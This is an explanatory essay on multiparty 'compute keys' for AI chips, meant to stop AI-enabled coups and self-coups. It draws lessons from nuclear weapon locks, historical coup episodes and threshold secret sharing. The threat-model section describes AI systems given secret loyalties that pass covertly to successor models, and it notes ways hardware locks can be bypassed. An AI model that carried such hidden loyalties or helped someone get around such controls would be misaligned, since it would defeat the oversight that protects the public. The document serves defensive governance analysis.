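# Choosing who holds the keys to frontier AI compute according to the power grab they must stop

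## What a compute key does, who could hold one, and which power grabs are at issue

A compute key is a cryptographic key for authorizing the use of computing power, or "compute." Specialized AI chips would need the key's signature to start a workload, keep running it, or accept new operating rules. Companies train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, on thousands of these chips in large data centers, and they need the same kind of chips to run many copies of a model. Several researchers have therefore proposed dividing control of the chips among parties who do not take orders from one another, such as a company, a regulator and a foreign government. Each party, or keyholder, would control one key, and the chips would run only if enough keyholders consented. The scheme's composition is the list of keyholders and the rule for which of them must agree.

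A power grab here means one person or a small group using advanced AI to take control of a state, or to escape the legal limits on an office they already hold. Who should hold the keys depends on whom they have to stop. For example, a key held by the chief executive may well stop a rogue engineer, but it does nothing to stop the chief executive.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described the idea early on in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though they were worried about risky training runs rather than coups. They suggested that several parties share control over whether a workload starts, through digital votes and vetoes. Engineers would modify the chips and their software so that processing begins only once every party has signed the workload. They suggested government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as keyholders, and cited as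 precedent the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person. They called the proposal speculative and thought perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

They also saw the main objection, that multiparty control makes it harder for a lone actor to do something drastic but gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. They noted that vetoes granted with good intentions have often blocked the progress they were meant to serve. An authorizing set is a group of keyholders whose joint consent is enough to permit use, and a blocking set is a group whose joint refusal is enough to prevent it. If all five keyholders must sign, each is a blocking set alone. If the threshold is lowered to any three, one keyholder can no longer block use, but three corrupt ones can authorize whatever they like.

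### Four things a key can control

A start key permits a large workload to begin but has no effect once the workload is running. A company that described its training run falsely and got its signatures can therefore finish it.

A renewable licence closes that gap by expiring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats control of renewal as a pause button that governments or international bodies can still use after the hardware has left the factory. The length of each licence matters most when soldiers control the data centre. Expiry works even when an "off" command would never arrive because someone has moved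 the chips, shielded them or unplugged the network. A stop key, meaning a key that can halt use already permitted, is therefore most dependable when it works by refusing renewal.

Keys can also control changes to the rules that chips enforce. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with an auxiliary processor that checks each workload against a set of rules, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. The processor would accept new rules only if enough pre-specified stakeholders had approved them. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. That last feature matters when judging who should hold the keys, because a smaller group may be able to lower the approval threshold. If seven of nine keyholders must approve a training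 run but five of nine can amend the rules, five keyholders can lower the threshold for training runs to five, which makes five the real threshold.

The fourth kind of key decrypts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer can encrypt the weights so that they are readable only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) pairs enclaves with a separate lock on the model itself, which makes the model useless to anyone without authorization. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* demonstrated a smaller version on Intel processors, in which two parties with different interests use a model under agreed terms. Its makers caution that it is not yet deployable because it is slow and the hardware has known vulnerabilities.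 The other three kinds of key are tied to chips, but a weight key is tied to the model and stops being useful once an unauthorized person has an unencrypted copy.

### One authorization from request to running chip

The most detailed circuit-level account comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across each chip, every block controlling some small operation the chip cannot do without. A block needs under 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of them would take up roughly half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. With several keyholders added to his design, an authorization would go like this:

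1. The company files a request that describes the workload: which model, how much computation, over what period, under what policy.
2. Each security block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes the nonces to the keyholders.
3. The keyholders examine the request. Those who consent sign.
4. If enough of them have signed, the company receives a licence valid for those nonces only and returns it to the chips.
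5. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is good, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
6. The allowance drops by one with every authorized operation. At zero the block halts the logic it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip will not work until it receives a new licence. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because its nonce will not match, or extract the signing key from the chip, because the key was never stored there.

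The composition of the group of authorizers matters at step 3, but Petrie puts the question of how they reach decisions outside his scope. He does recommend a quorum, because a thief who obtained a sole signing key could issue unlimited valid licences, which would make the mechanism worthless. An attacker could also disable the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the key. To prevent this, Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

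There are two standard ways to require consent from several parties. With multisignature, each keyholder has a separate key, and the chip checks for enough valid signatures. With threshold signing, the parties hold shares of a single private key and produce one signature together, without anyone assembling the whole key. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), threshold signing is already the most widely deployed use of multiparty cryptography in blockchains, so the mathematics has been used for years to protect real money. It is practical because the parties jointly compute only a short signature. Running the model itself by joint computation would be far too slow, since the same survey puts the best such system at about five minutes per token (a fragment of a word) for a small language model.

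Whether keyholders have separate keys or shares of one key affects whether they can be replaced. If a manufacturer wires five keyholders' public keys into a chip, those five remain its keyholders for as long as the chip is in use. With shares, the chip stores one public key, and the current holders can issue new shares to a new group. But nobody can prove that the old group erased its shares, and enough old shares can still produce a valid signature.

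To estimate the odds of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Unless one signature covers a great many nonces, no minister or judge will sign them personally. Instead, people will approve a workload for some period, and an automated service, which somebody has to run, will issue the licences.

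### Whoever controls the signing key holds the authority

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) makes this point about a scheme much more democratic than most. In its model, the people affected by an AI agent contribute a special governance currency for or against letting it run. To stop the rich from buying the result, the mechanism takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares the sum. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and a single objector gives 36. The supporters score (2+2+2+2+2)² = 100 and the objector scores 6² = 36, so the agent may run even though the objector spent more than all the supporters together. The result then becomes a signed licence that names the model, its compute budget, the time window and the policy.

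The chip checks a signature and has no access to the vote. If the objector who lost 36 to 100 also controls the signing key, they can withhold the licence and keep the agent off. The company that runs the agent could likewise lose the vote and sign a licence anyway if it controlled the key. Chandra and colleagues conclude that whoever holds the key the chip accepts is the governance authority, and that custody of the key is a basic assumption of the design rather than an implementation detail. The possible custodians they mention are a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives, a set number of whom must sign.

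The same is true of any group of keyholders named in a statute or company charter. If a law names nine keyholders but one contractor runs the signing service and can make it sign without them, that contractor is in effect the only keyholder. So the first question about a proposal is where the signatures are physically generated and who can log in there.

In their design, licences are approved and signed slowly and online, while the chip does the metering and halting without needing to contact anyone. A power failure at the regulator therefore does not halt a hospital's AI system mid-task, but a keyholder's change of mind also has no effect until the current licence runs out.

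### What hardware can do now

No working version of the full scheme seems to exist, and its separate parts are at very different stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs was rated speculative, the lowest rating. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no prototype and listed these questions as unsolved: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

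| Part of a compute-key scheme | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider refuses service to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Licence checks using security features already on commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licence checks that withstand a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches embedded throughout the chip | Requires research and development |
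| Remote disablement of chips | Requires research and development; speculative politically |
| Approval by several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The last rating is probably too low for the cryptography and about right for the institutions. Joint signing is in daily use elsewhere, but nobody has demonstrated a chip that requires it together with a set of offices that can operate it. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and worked from published documents, so the ratings would not reflect a company's private prototype. Four months later, Chandra and colleagues still treated custody of the signing key as an assumption of their model.

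Weight protection is further along. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), it is achievable on current hardware for smaller models, and the main difficulty at frontier scale is extending the enclave's protection to the AI chips themselves. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* reports that Google's Private AI Compute already runs Gemini models inside enclaves on Google's own AI chips. This shows that enclaves can support a large commercial service, but the arrangement does not require Google to get a second party's consent to access its model.

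A data center could already require several signatures in the software that schedules its jobs. Sastry and colleagues note that such rules need not be built into hardware, but that software is easy to modify, including for malicious actors. A signature requirement in software would restrain staff without administrator rights, but the people who appoint the administrators could have it removed in an afternoon.

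### The power grabs at issue

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of what keyholders might have to stop. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and identifies three factors that would make a coup easier.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaces them with obedient machines no longer has to persuade anyone. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says current law might well permit military robots built to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions, so this could happen legally. A keyholder asked to approve such a system might find no legal problem with it.

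The second factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to train their successors to serve the executive covertly, and those successors could do the same to the next generation, until compromised systems reach the military. Compute keys do not detect this. As Chandra and colleagues point out, the hardware can at best verify which model ran and how much computation it used. Someone must judge separately whether the result was harmful. Keys do give outsiders repeated chances to raise that question, since each new generation needs its own training run and each large run needs signatures.

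The third is exclusive access, where a handful of executives or officials have capabilities nobody else can match. Keys bear most directly on this danger, because AI copies run on chips and stop working when the chips' licence lapses. Davidson and colleagues take an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ operations per second by 2030 and divide it by the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that a human brain is thought to use. This gives between a million and ten billion human-equivalent copies, and even a million would be a large staff for a conspiracy.

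Their whole argument relies on capabilities that did not exist when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try. They name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. Their reasoning, and the ways someone might misuse a data center, suggest six threat actors to plan for.

A rogue employee has legitimate access to some systems and perhaps to one key, and must act without being noticed. The firm's leaders can give that employee orders, control what outsiders learn about a workload, and choose the firm's own keyholders. A head of government may attempt a self-coup, an unlawful seizure of power by someone who already holds office lawfully. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says such a leader tends to pack the courts and legislature with loyalists and remove the checks one by one, as in Venezuela, so the coup doesn't happen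 on any single day. He considers established democracies fairly robust against military coups but noticeably less robust against self-coups. This makes it harder to choose keyholders, because several of the obvious candidates are offices that such a leader tries to fill.

A military faction poses a different problem because it can seize the building and threaten the people in it. It may need only a small part of the armed forces, because coups succeed by convincing everyone else that the outcome is settled. A foreign state might steal weights, divert chips, plant a secret loyalty in a model, or pressure a keyholder from abroad. Lastly, a firm and its own government may act together. They would then control both the machines and the police, and one or the other could pressure most domestic keyholders.

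### Who could hold a key

Officers of the AI company understand the workload better than anyone and can respond within minutes, but they work for its leaders. The executive, either the head of government personally or an agency such as a regulator, is legally responsible for security and has access to secret intelligence.

A legislature could appoint a keyholder whom only the legislature can dismiss. A court could hold a key and sign requests that meet a legal test. Courts are used to giving reasons for their decisions, but they have less experience judging training runs at short notice.

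Allied states are outside the domestic chain of command, so a president cannot dismiss them as keyholders. But they have their own interests and may withhold consent to extract an unrelated concession, a problem known as hold-up. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the most distinctive advantages of hardware guarantees in international governance. Ansari describes a related proposal under which a chip's licence would need approval from all or most of a fixed group of governments. An international body could also hold a key under a treaty, with inspectors and staff who answer to many members.

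Members of a citizen panel, drawn by lot or chosen by the people an AI system affects, would have no office to protect. The contribution scheme of Chandra and colleagues is one elaborate way to turn such a group's opinion into a licence. Other possible keyholders include independent auditors, escrow agents, and the chip manufacturer. In one version described by Sastry and colleagues, the manufacturer would administer licences that a regulator renews.

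Each of these keyholders needs to know what it is signing, but some of the details will be trade or military secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might someday establish particular facts about a workload without revealing the rest. Until then, a keyholder depends largely on descriptions from the party that wants the signature.

### Chips without keys

A key holder's refusal affects only chips that have the lock. Manufacturers cannot build new circuitry into chips they have already sold, so locked chips would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add integrated hardware to the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started work in October 2026, it would complete this transition between mid-2030 and the second half of 2034. Changing the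 firmware on existing chips could be much quicker if the chip designers cooperate, but someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to defeat a firmware lock by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature.

How much a gap matters depends on its absolute size. Davidson and colleagues use a 2030 estimate that corresponds to about a hundred million H100-class chips. If keys cover 95 percent of them and every keyholder refuses, five million chips still run, which is plenty for somebody planning a coup. By the same arithmetic as before, those chips could support between 50,000 and 500 million human-equivalent copies. Chips that drop to reduced capacity instead of shutting down leave a similar remainder. Ansari cites a design from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip keeps 1 percent of its performance, so a hundred million unlicensed chips would still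 have the output of a million.

The relevant computation also doesn't all have to take place in one supervised building. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Developers can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, which then needs less hardware, and a military robot runs on whatever processor its builder put in it. The hardest gap to close is that a government able to make its own advanced chips can make them without keys. Controlling the supply also relies on chipmaking being concentrated in a few companies, as it is now, and that may not last.

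## Naming the adversary first: the case of nuclear weapon locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right number. Sastry and colleagues had PALs in mind as a precedent for a compute key, and they are probably the best one available, since the United States has relied on them for about sixty years. But American officials introduced PALs to stop particular adversaries, who did not include the president.

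### Whom the first locks were against

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, although US law required Americans to keep custody of them in peacetime. That year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases and came to doubt that Americans really had custody. As the story is usually told, they saw allied aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey, loaded with working nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and one young American sentry guarding them with a carbine. When asked what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

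Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, sent its report to the White House and arranged copies for the secretaries of state and defense. The record of a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) shows officials telling the committee on 1 May 1962 that the president would resume dispersing nuclear weapons to allied forces. Five weeks later John F. Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands. Attached was a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four things a lock might be for, each harder to achieve than the one before:

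1. stopping a single deranged individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt with the lone individual, at least in part. He thought no available lock could fully defeat seizure by force, because that would also require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He then declined to pick an objective and worked out how fast the government could install the best equipment available.

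The cost of the locks depended on whom they were meant to stop. The cheapest of Wiesner's five programs cost $2.9 million and covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Locking every weapon assigned to allied forces would have cost $10.2 million. Kennedy chose the largest program, at $23.4 million, which also covered weapons that American forces held for NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. He paid more than twice as much to lock his own forces' weapons as well as his allies'. The order did not cover weapons based in the United States.

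People still disagree about how far the locks were aimed at Americans. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has collected much of the declassified record, argues in his message *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) that the locks were meant to guard against physical capture and to keep control of weapons in allied hands, and that they had nothing to do with American launch officers. Yet in slides he prepared two months later (Bellovin, 2004), he lists "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" as adversaries, along with enemy countries, terrorists and allies, and marks allies as the original motivation. The two statements are compatible if "launch officers" means the crews of long-range missiles at home. In the earlier message, he also allows that a desperate junior officer on the German front might have fired without permission, and Wiesner's third objective explicitly mentions American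 forces.

Bellovin also remarks that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept a lock whose stated purpose was to restrain American generals. Anyone choosing keyholders faces the same problem. The adversary a sponsor can name in public may not be the one that matters most, and a set of keys designed to stop the named adversary may fail to stop the other.

### How the lock works

The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked an electrical circuit, while others covered the socket for an arming plug that the bomb needed to work. Under Wiesner's program, crews would store those plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Later weapons had electromechanical switches with four-digit codes, then six-digit codes, with separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon. The most recent publicly described type uses twelve digits.

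A code of a few digits would be easy to guess with unlimited attempts, so later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. It was harder to stop someone from ignoring the lock and rewiring the bomb. From 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory tried to prevent this by designing the weapon to fail if anyone interfered with the lock. After an attempted bypass, the weapon has to go back to the factory. How the code acts on the firing circuits remains secret, so claims that nobody can bypass a modern PAL rest largely on the word of people who helped build or study them.

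The same lock stops different people depending on who holds the code. Wiesner's memo points out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had the code, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was before, and the lock would stop allies and thieves but not him. If the code were moved up to headquarters, the lock would stop the officer too. Compute keys likewise restrain only the people who cannot make the signing service sign.

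For decades, the Navy's weapons at sea generally had no PALs, because a ship's crew includes no foreign custodians, capture is unlikely, and a submarine may be unable to receive a code. Some naval weapons had PALs that crews activated only when they brought the weapons ashore. Other gaps were less deliberate. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still lacked PALs, twelve years after Kennedy's order.

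### The code lock and the two-person rule

Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon, but that requirement comes mainly from a separate safeguard, a procedure called the two-person rule. A PAL opens for anyone who enters the right code. The description has some basis, because some of the mechanical locks let two people hold half the code each.

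On a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that a launch order is valid. In a Minuteman missile control center, two officers compare the code in the order with a sealed authenticator code kept in a safe with two locks. Both must then turn their keys at the same time, and a crew in another control center must do the same. Personnel screening also removes people with worrying histories or behavior from such posts.

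The table compares these measures against five possible adversaries. Its entries are judgments based on what each measure does, because no public test covers all of them.

| Measure | Lone officer | Allied custodian | Thief | Host-nation troops | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Stops him if he lacks the code | Stops him; the original purpose | Delays him, and may disable the weapon | Delays them, and may disable the weapon | No restraint |
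| Two-person rule | Stops him unless the second person colludes | Works only if an American must take part | No restraint | No restraint | No restraint |
| Personnel screening | Lowers the risk | Weak, since the ally chooses its own officers | Helps only against inside accomplices | No restraint | No restraint |
| Sealed authenticators | Stop him passing off a false order as genuine | Help only if he needs an American crew to act | No restraint | No restraint | No restraint |

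The last column follows from US policy, under which only the president may order nuclear use. The president carries codes that prove to the military that the order is genuine. Other people hold the separate PAL codes and release them when such an order arrives. The second officer in the control center confirms that the order is authentic but has no formal vote on whether it is wise.

Some presidents have delegated part of their authority to use nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), North American air defense commanders were once authorized to fire nuclear weapons in combat without specific presidential approval. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, was authorized to retaliate against a confirmed attack if the president was unavailable. This kind of delegation lets more people authorize nuclear use, but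 it doesn't give anyone a veto over the president.

An officer who thinks an order is unlawful has a duty to refuse it, so a president still depends on people to some extent. An automated signing service that follows the executive's instructions would lack even that check.

PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, strengthened the presidency. Before them, a general with custody of nuclear weapons could in practice have used them. One senior officer later recalled worrying that the head of Strategic Air Command was unstable and had the means to launch the force. PALs moved that power from the people with the weapons to the people with the codes. If a government put similar locks on AI chips and left the codes with the executive, a head of government planning a self-coup would have firmer control of the chips than before.

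AI security practice has already borrowed the two-person rule for its proper purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) treats dual authorization as a defense against insiders and calls for two approvals for sensitive operations on AI models or the keys that protect them. When the operation concerns model weights, at least one designated custodian must take part. The standard also repeats older government advice to consider rotating the duty, because two people who always work together may collude. These measures aren't meant to stop the organization's leaders, who can appoint both people.

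There are better nuclear precedents for consent by several parties. Where an ally owned the missile or aircraft and the United States controlled the warhead, neither could use the weapon without the other, so each was a blocking set. That was a genuine division of power between governments, and PALs made the American half of it credible. (Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads but not the means to authorize their use, had possession without that kind of control.)

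The Soviet Union may have divided consent to a nuclear launch among three top officials. One account in Sokolski and Tertrais's volume describes a "permission command" that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff were supposed to form jointly. By the same account, the general staff and the rocket forces could technically have given the launch command without it. The details remain unclear, but this is the kind of bypass to look for in any list of keyholders.

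### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of nuclear weapons, calls the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give a proper order and never work otherwise. A stricter lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it adds ways for a proper order to fail, such as a lost code or a broken radio link. The American military resisted permissive action links (PALs) for years partly for this reason. It accepted them when it saw that it could spread locked weapons across more bases, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without giving up control over their use.

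The best-known story about the dilemma comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who reported that Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman unlock codes to 00000000 so that nothing would delay a launch, and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force has told Congress that a code of eight zeros was never used to enable a Minuteman missile. Bellovin points out that Blair was describing a use control system, which governs the missile, rather than a PAL, which is part of the bomb. Still, he was not particularly surprised by the code, given how worried the Pentagon was about locks that might prevent use. Something similar could easily happen with compute keys, because a keyholder who cares mostly about keeping the chips running could set the signing service to approve every request.

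Britain gave "always" more weight than "never" and relied on its officers to prevent unauthorized use. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet summarizing a BBC *Newsnight* investigation, the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended PALs in 1966. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest its officers might defy orders, and the government later decided the locks were unnecessary. Smith's *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (2007) adds that until 1998 a small metal key, like one for a bicycle lock, was enough to arm the Royal Air Force's bombs. A BBC passage reproduced in The Daily Parker's *British nuclear security* (2007) confirms that these bombs had no code and no second key to stop a rogue individual.

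The Navy could reasonably have argued that a submarine might need to act after an attack had destroyed everyone able to send it a code. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister for that situation. Acton (2007) reports that the orders may tell the commander to use his own judgement, and that senior naval figures thought a commander might do so even if told to retaliate. But in the reply we have from 1966, the Navy appealed to honor instead, treating the question of whom the lock was against as an insult and leaving it unanswered. A founder or president asked to accept a lock aimed at them may well react the same way.

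None of these accounts describes a British officer abusing this trust. That is some evidence that discipline can work as a safeguard, but the Royal Navy had centuries to build it, and the leading AI companies are much younger.

### Algeria, April 1961

According to a popular story, France exploded a nuclear device in the Sahara to keep it from mutinous generals. Bellovin repeats the story as a reason Americans worried about their allies. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), traces it to a two-page article from 1968 that relied largely on one anonymous participant. Tertrais has since reconstructed the events from memoirs, interviews and information from the French atomic energy commission. His account is less dramatic but more useful.

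On the night of 21 April 1961, four generals who opposed Algerian independence launched a coup in Algiers. At the Reggane test site in the Sahara, technicians were preparing a nuclear device for a test they had recently postponed to 1 May. President Charles de Gaulle moved the test to an earlier date. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, contacted Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels. The two men knew each other well. The French commander for the Sahara then joined the revolt and ordered the base to obey Challe. Thiry hesitated for about a day, while some of the troops around him openly sympathized with the coup. He detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The rebel leaders had given up about four hours earlier, but no one at the base knew.

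Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. Fear of capture and the rising desert heat both influenced Thiry's timing, but the device was probably never in real danger. The generals had made no plan to seize it, and they could hardly have used it as a weapon because it depended on an automated assembly mechanism in the test tower.

So the episode is weak evidence that rebels will try to steal a bomb, but better evidence that control of a bomb can depend on its custodian's choice. For a day, control of the device depended on one man, General Thiry, who had contradictory orders from two sets of superiors. The device had no PAL, but if it had needed a code from Paris, the rebels could not have set it off even with Thiry's help. A code kept at Reggane would have left the decision with Thiry. A domestic keyholder could face the same choice in a contested transfer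 of power, and a rule to follow the lawful government's instructions would be of limited help while two groups claimed to be that government.

### Incirlik, July 2016

At Incirlik air base in southern Turkey, PALs came close to facing the kind of adversary they were designed for. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports that the United States stored about 50 B61 nuclear bombs there when part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) reports that a Turkish aircraft from the base took off during the attempt to refuel the fighters that bombed the country's parliament. The base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, which they refused, and Turkish authorities later arrested him. According to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017),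 the base was sealed off for several hours, departing flights were banned, and the base ran on backup generators for most of a week.

The Americans therefore had to worry about both the Turkish plotters on the base and the Turkish government, which was cutting off the base's electricity. Neither is known to have gone near the bombs. Fighter Sweep quotes a US military spokesman as saying that all American assets in Turkey were under control and that "there was no attempt to challenge that status." If so, the locks were never tested, and the episode is little evidence of how they would have held up against a serious attempt.

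The PAL was also one of several barriers. According to reports Woolf cites, the bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, behind a double fence with American guards, and were too heavy to move without proper equipment. She explains that these features are meant to delay intruders while security forces regain control. Some people she cites thought a determined group with inside help might eventually get past the PALs too, though she considers the whole scenario extremely unlikely to succeed.

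Foreign control of the codes still helped, because neither side in Turkey could have obtained them by arresting a Turkish minister or judge. The same would be true of a compute key held in an allied capital. It would not be true if a copy were kept on site, and some US air bases have kept encrypted PAL codes on hand. The weapons were also protected by an American force already on the base, with orders to retake them. Most data centers have no such force, and in a coup the soldiers best placed to retake a data center may be the ones who seized it.

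## Writing each threat as the set of keys it could control

Kennedy's science adviser described the adversaries of a nuclear lock in words. Someone choosing keyholders can be more exact by listing the keys each threat could control and checking whether those keys are enough to get a workload approved. With nine keyholders, this takes a few minutes on paper and shows when a proposal makes two promises that can't both be kept. Cryptographers developed the mathematics for a different purpose, protecting a secret that no single person should know.

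### Any five of nine

Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they have at least six members, who must be able to open every lock. The cabinet therefore needs a separate lock for each of the 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven.

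*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) replaces the padlocks in this textbook puzzle with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, but k − 1 points are not enough to determine that curve. A dealer picks a random curve of this degree whose height at zero is the secret, then gives each of n people a share, which is the curve's height at a different nonzero point. Any k of them can combine their shares to work out the curve and find the secret.

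Suppose the secret is 7, any two of three people should be able to recover it, and all arithmetic wraps around at 11, as hours do at 12. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. Its heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which wrap to 10, 2 and 5, and each person receives one of these as a share. The first two people subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which wraps to 3. That is the slope, so the height at zero, which is the secret, is 10 − 3 = 7. The first person alone knows one point on the line. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through that point, and all eleven are equally likely, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

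Shamir recommended setting n to 2k − 1 for robustness, and five out of nine fits that formula. The key can then be recovered after any four shares are destroyed, and a thief who steals four of the remaining five still learns nothing about it. Shamir also noted that one member's veto can paralyze a mutually suspicious group that requires everyone's consent. He suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

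Under a k-of-n rule, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is five under a 5-of-9 rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses k-of-n voting among states on new rules for chips and gives the number as n − k. That is one too few, because four refusals under a 5-of-9 rule would leave five keyholders willing to sign.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) requires every party, not just a threshold number, to approve a frontier training run before it starts, as does the early proposal by Sastry and colleagues. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who decides, with options ranging from the chip's owner acting alone to a quorum of states.

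### Nine keys that are not alike

A threshold treats keys as interchangeable, but most keyholders are not. Suppose nine keyholders have one key each: two company officers (F1 and F2), the executive (E), an appointee of the legislature (L), a court (J), two allied states (A1 and A2), an international body (I) and a citizen panel (C). If each has a one in ten chance of wrongly signing a dangerous request, independently of the others, the chance that five or more sign it is about 1 in 1,100.

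Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a head of government gains control of all six domestic keys at once. That is eleven times as likely as all the independent failures put together. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Adding more domestic keyholders while still requiring a majority would reduce the risk from independent failures but not the risk from a head of government who can control them all.

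Engineers who run one service across many computers have the same problem. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) argues that counting machines is not enough because faults and attacks are often coordinated, and cites an example in which servers differ by location and operating system. A power cut can take out every server in one building, and a software flaw every server with the same operating system. cryptobern's blog post of the same name, about that work, repeats a warning from Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, that independent failure is an "absolutely unrealistic assumption." Keyholders can similarly be compromised together if they share an employer, appointing authority or police force.

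### Five threats as sets of keys

An authorization rule can list the groups whose signatures suffice, instead of counting members. The full list is called an access structure, and its only requirement is that adding a signature never invalidates an authorization. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in *Multiple assignment scheme* how to share a secret under any such list, using a method they first presented in 1987.

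An adversary structure lists every group that a threat actor might control. Hirt and Maurer (1997) brought this idea to the study of joint computation in *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation*. Anyone who can control a group can also control any part of it, so a designer only has to check the largest groups on the list. Similarly, *Strongly Multiplicative and 3-Multiplicative Linear Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) notes that an access structure can often be described by its smallest authorizing sets alone.

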